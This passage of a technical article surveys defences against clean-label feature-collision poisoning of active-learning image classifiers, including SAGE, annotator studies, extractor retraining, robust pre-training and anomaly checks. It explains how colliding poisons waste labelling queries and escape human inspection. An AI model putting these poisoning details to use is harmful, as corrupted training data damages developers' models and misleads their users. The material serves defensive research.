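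SAGE's results were weaker on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, where it found 126 of 250 poisons. When Han and colleagues drew SAGE's clean examples at random rather than balancing the classes, it removed 1,500 to 2,200 clean images instead of a few hundred.

Han and colleagues tested SAGE on complete, labelled datasets, not in active learning. Its formula doesn't use the class labels of the images it checks, so a developer could in principle run it on an unlabelled pool. The contradiction alarm could supply the two verified poisons after a few queries.

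SAGE relies on poisons resembling one another. In the CIFAR-10 tests they all came from one class, but colliding poisons come from every class and may coincide only on the extractor that the attacker chose. On SAGE's own extractor, a poisoned horse image may have features similar to those of other horses. Running SAGE on the attacked extractor would make the poisons' features coincide again, but cosine similarity divides by the length of each vector, so it is undefined for all-zero features and depends on leftover noise for features near zero. Ordinary distance would work better there, and would make the method similar to the collision check described above.

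### What human inspectors miss

Verifying examples for SAGE takes expert scrutiny, because people rarely notice small perturbations at a glance. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) recruited 48 professional annotators from three data labelling companies. They made 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and poisoned 10% of each set, using a different attack for each. Three annotators inspected each set, looking at every image with its label and deciding whether it was clean.

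On average, the annotators missed over 86% of the poisons in the five attacks that perturbed images but kept the correct labels. Flagging images at random would miss about 90%. Each annotator inspected only one set, so the 86% figure comes from about 15 of the 48 people.

Annotators also flagged 9.13% of the clean images across the study. At these rates, annotators inspecting 1,000 images that include 100 such poisons would catch at most 14 of them and reject about 82 clean images. Human inspection of single images is therefore almost useless for filtering out this kind of poison.

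All five attacks were clean-label backdoors, and CIFAR-10 images are tiny, so people might be better at spotting colliding poisons in larger photographs. Still, the study supports Müller and Böttinger's claim that annotators would overlook their poisons. It is also a harder test for an attacker than the SageMaker experiment with Double-Cross, because the study's annotators knew they were looking for manipulated data.

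People were much better at spotting wrong labels, catching 91.67% of them when the attack changed nothing else. This suggests that inspectors would be more useful if they were shown pairs of images with nearly equal features. They could then notice that, for example, one shows a horse and the other a ship, without having to find any noise.

Mistakes during verification can severely weaken a defence that relies on trusted data. Zeng and colleagues tested a detector that found 99.95% of poisons using 100 clean reference images, but only 3.11% when one of those images was poisoned. Han and colleagues did not test how SAGE performs if one of its supposedly clean examples is a poison.

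Meta-Sift, from the same paper, selects clean reference data automatically. It looks for a split of the dataset where a model trained on one part does badly on the other. In most of the attacks tested on CIFAR-10, it could select 1,000 images without including a poison. But it needs labels and assumes that poisons make up less than half of each class, so defenders could not rely on it after an attacker has filled 96% of the labelled set with poisons.

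### Unfreezing the extractor

Retraining the extractor removes the collision itself. Müller and Böttinger report that training the extractor together with the head "completely negates" the attack, though they give no accuracy figures and don't describe the training. The result is plausible because every poison is correctly labelled. Once the extractor can separate the horses from the ships, the 500 poisons become slightly noisy but useful training images, and the effort of labelling them is no longer wasted.

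The collision could slow retraining at first. Each ResNet-50 feature is an average of values that the network has cut off at zero. If an image's features are all exactly zero, all those values were at or below the cut-off, so the gradient that would change the extractor is also zero. Poisons that collide exactly therefore don't change the extractor, at least until training on other examples has moved their features off zero. Müller and Böttinger's poisons had small nonzero features, so this would not have stopped their retraining.

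They nevertheless consider unfreezing the extractor an unsatisfactory defence. Training it requires many labels, which a developer doesn't have at the start, so the attacker can waste queries until the developer has enough. It also takes far more computation than training a head. Finally, the extractor may overfit, which is why they originally froze it.

Adaptation methods that train few parameters weaken the last two objections. For a 768 by 768 weight matrix, for example, LoRA at rank 8 trains 12,288 parameters instead of 589,824, which reduces the risk of overfitting and takes less memory. The developer would still have to rerun the extractor after every update instead of reusing stored features, and 20 labels may be too few to train even this many parameters well.

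A light change to the extractor, such as LoRA, may also leave the collision in place. In experiments by Pulfer and colleagues, images made to fool the public DINOv2 model still fooled versions adapted with LoRA, but mostly failed against fully fine-tuned ones. Those versions apparently had not been trained on the attack images, whereas an active learner would train on the poisons with their correct labels. This should help it separate the colliding images, but it isn't clear how many labels it would need.

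A developer could instead switch to another frozen extractor once the contradictions appear. The labels are correct, so the developer only has to compute new features and train a new head. This takes one pass through the data and avoids training a large network on a few labels. It should work if the poisons don't also collide on the new extractor, and they probably won't, since attacks often fail to transfer. An attacker could prepare for the switch by making each poison collide on several popular extractors at once, but this would probably make the noise more visible.

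### Robust extractors and adversarial retraining

Whoever trains the extractor could make collisions harder to produce. In *Pre-Training Robust Feature Extractor Against Clean-Label Data Poisoning Attacks*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2022) propose pre-training that reduces how far adversarial changes can move an image's features and increases the distance between categories. They report that this greatly reduces the success of several clean-label attacks on models that reuse the extractor.

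The benefit against collisions follows from a short calculation. Suppose a perturbation of length $\|\delta\|$ can move the features by at most $L\|\delta\|$, and that the features of a horse and a ship are a distance $D$ apart. To make them collide, the attacker needs perturbations with

$$\|\delta_{\text{horse}}\|+\|\delta_{\text{ship}}\|\;\ge\;\frac{D}{L}$$

Pre-training of this kind lowers $L$ and raises $D$, so the attacker has to add more noise. The extra noise could make the poisons noticeable to annotators, although a collision is still possible.

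Making a feature extractor more robust can reduce its accuracy. Peri and colleagues tested extractors trained to resist small adversarial changes to their inputs. These stopped 98.6% of attacks that surround a target with poisons, but their average accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 85%, compared with 94% for ordinary extractors. A developer would lose this accuracy whether or not anyone attacked. The Deep k-NN filter stopped all the attacks in the same test and left accuracy at 93.9%, so robust extractors would be worth using only where such filters fail.

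*Active Learning Under Malicious Mislabeling and Poisoning Attacks* (Lin, Luley and Xiong, 2021) builds adversarial examples into active learning. The learner selects images that differ from those already labelled, then creates altered copies of the labelled images as extra training data. The copies keep the original images' labels, so they use none of the labelling budget. After each round, the developer measures accuracy on a protected set of labelled images. If accuracy has dropped by more than a chosen amount, three more people relabel the newest batch.

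The main test used 3,000 training images of airplanes and frogs from CIFAR-10. In the attack, one of eleven annotators labelled every airplane a frog. The method reached the target accuracy of 89% with about a third of the training images, while a learner using random selection stayed near 50%. That baseline is surprisingly low, because if the annotators shared the work equally, only about 9% of the airplanes would have had maliciously false labels, which should not reduce a two-class model to guessing.

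In a smaller test with targeted feature collisions, the method matched the overall accuracy of random selection with about half as many labels, as it had without an attack. Targeted poisons are meant to leave overall accuracy unchanged, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether the defence stopped them.

The safeguards of Lin and colleagues are also poorly suited to the collision attack. Relabelling would reveal no errors, because the labels are correct. Accuracy might also never drop enough to trigger relabelling, since a learner that wastes every query can stay at its starting accuracy. A developer should therefore also check whether accuracy improves as labels accumulate. Altered copies of the poisons would help mainly if the extractor could learn from them.

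### New data and anomalies

Filtering has a drawback specific to active learning. Double-Cross argues that the examples an anomaly detector would remove are often the new and unusual ones that a learner most needs. This is a serious problem for any filter that treats rarity as evidence of an attack. For example, microscope slides may activate few of the features of an extractor trained on everyday photographs, so a strict length check could remove the images the developer wants to learn about.

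The best way to check for anomalies is to look for examples with similar features but conflicting labels, rather than for rare features alone. Pictures of a new kind of object may all have unusual features, but they also look alike and usually get the same label. Colliding poisons have nearly the same features even though they look different and get different labels. A developer can therefore leave the first few examples from any unusual region of feature space in the pool, and stop requesting labels for that region only once their labels conflict.

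Some genuine data would also trigger this rule, such as the questions about text in pictures that Karamcheti and colleagues' models could not learn. Stopping would be reasonable there too, since more labels would do little for a head that cannot tell the examples apart. The developer can set those examples aside and return to them with a better extractor.
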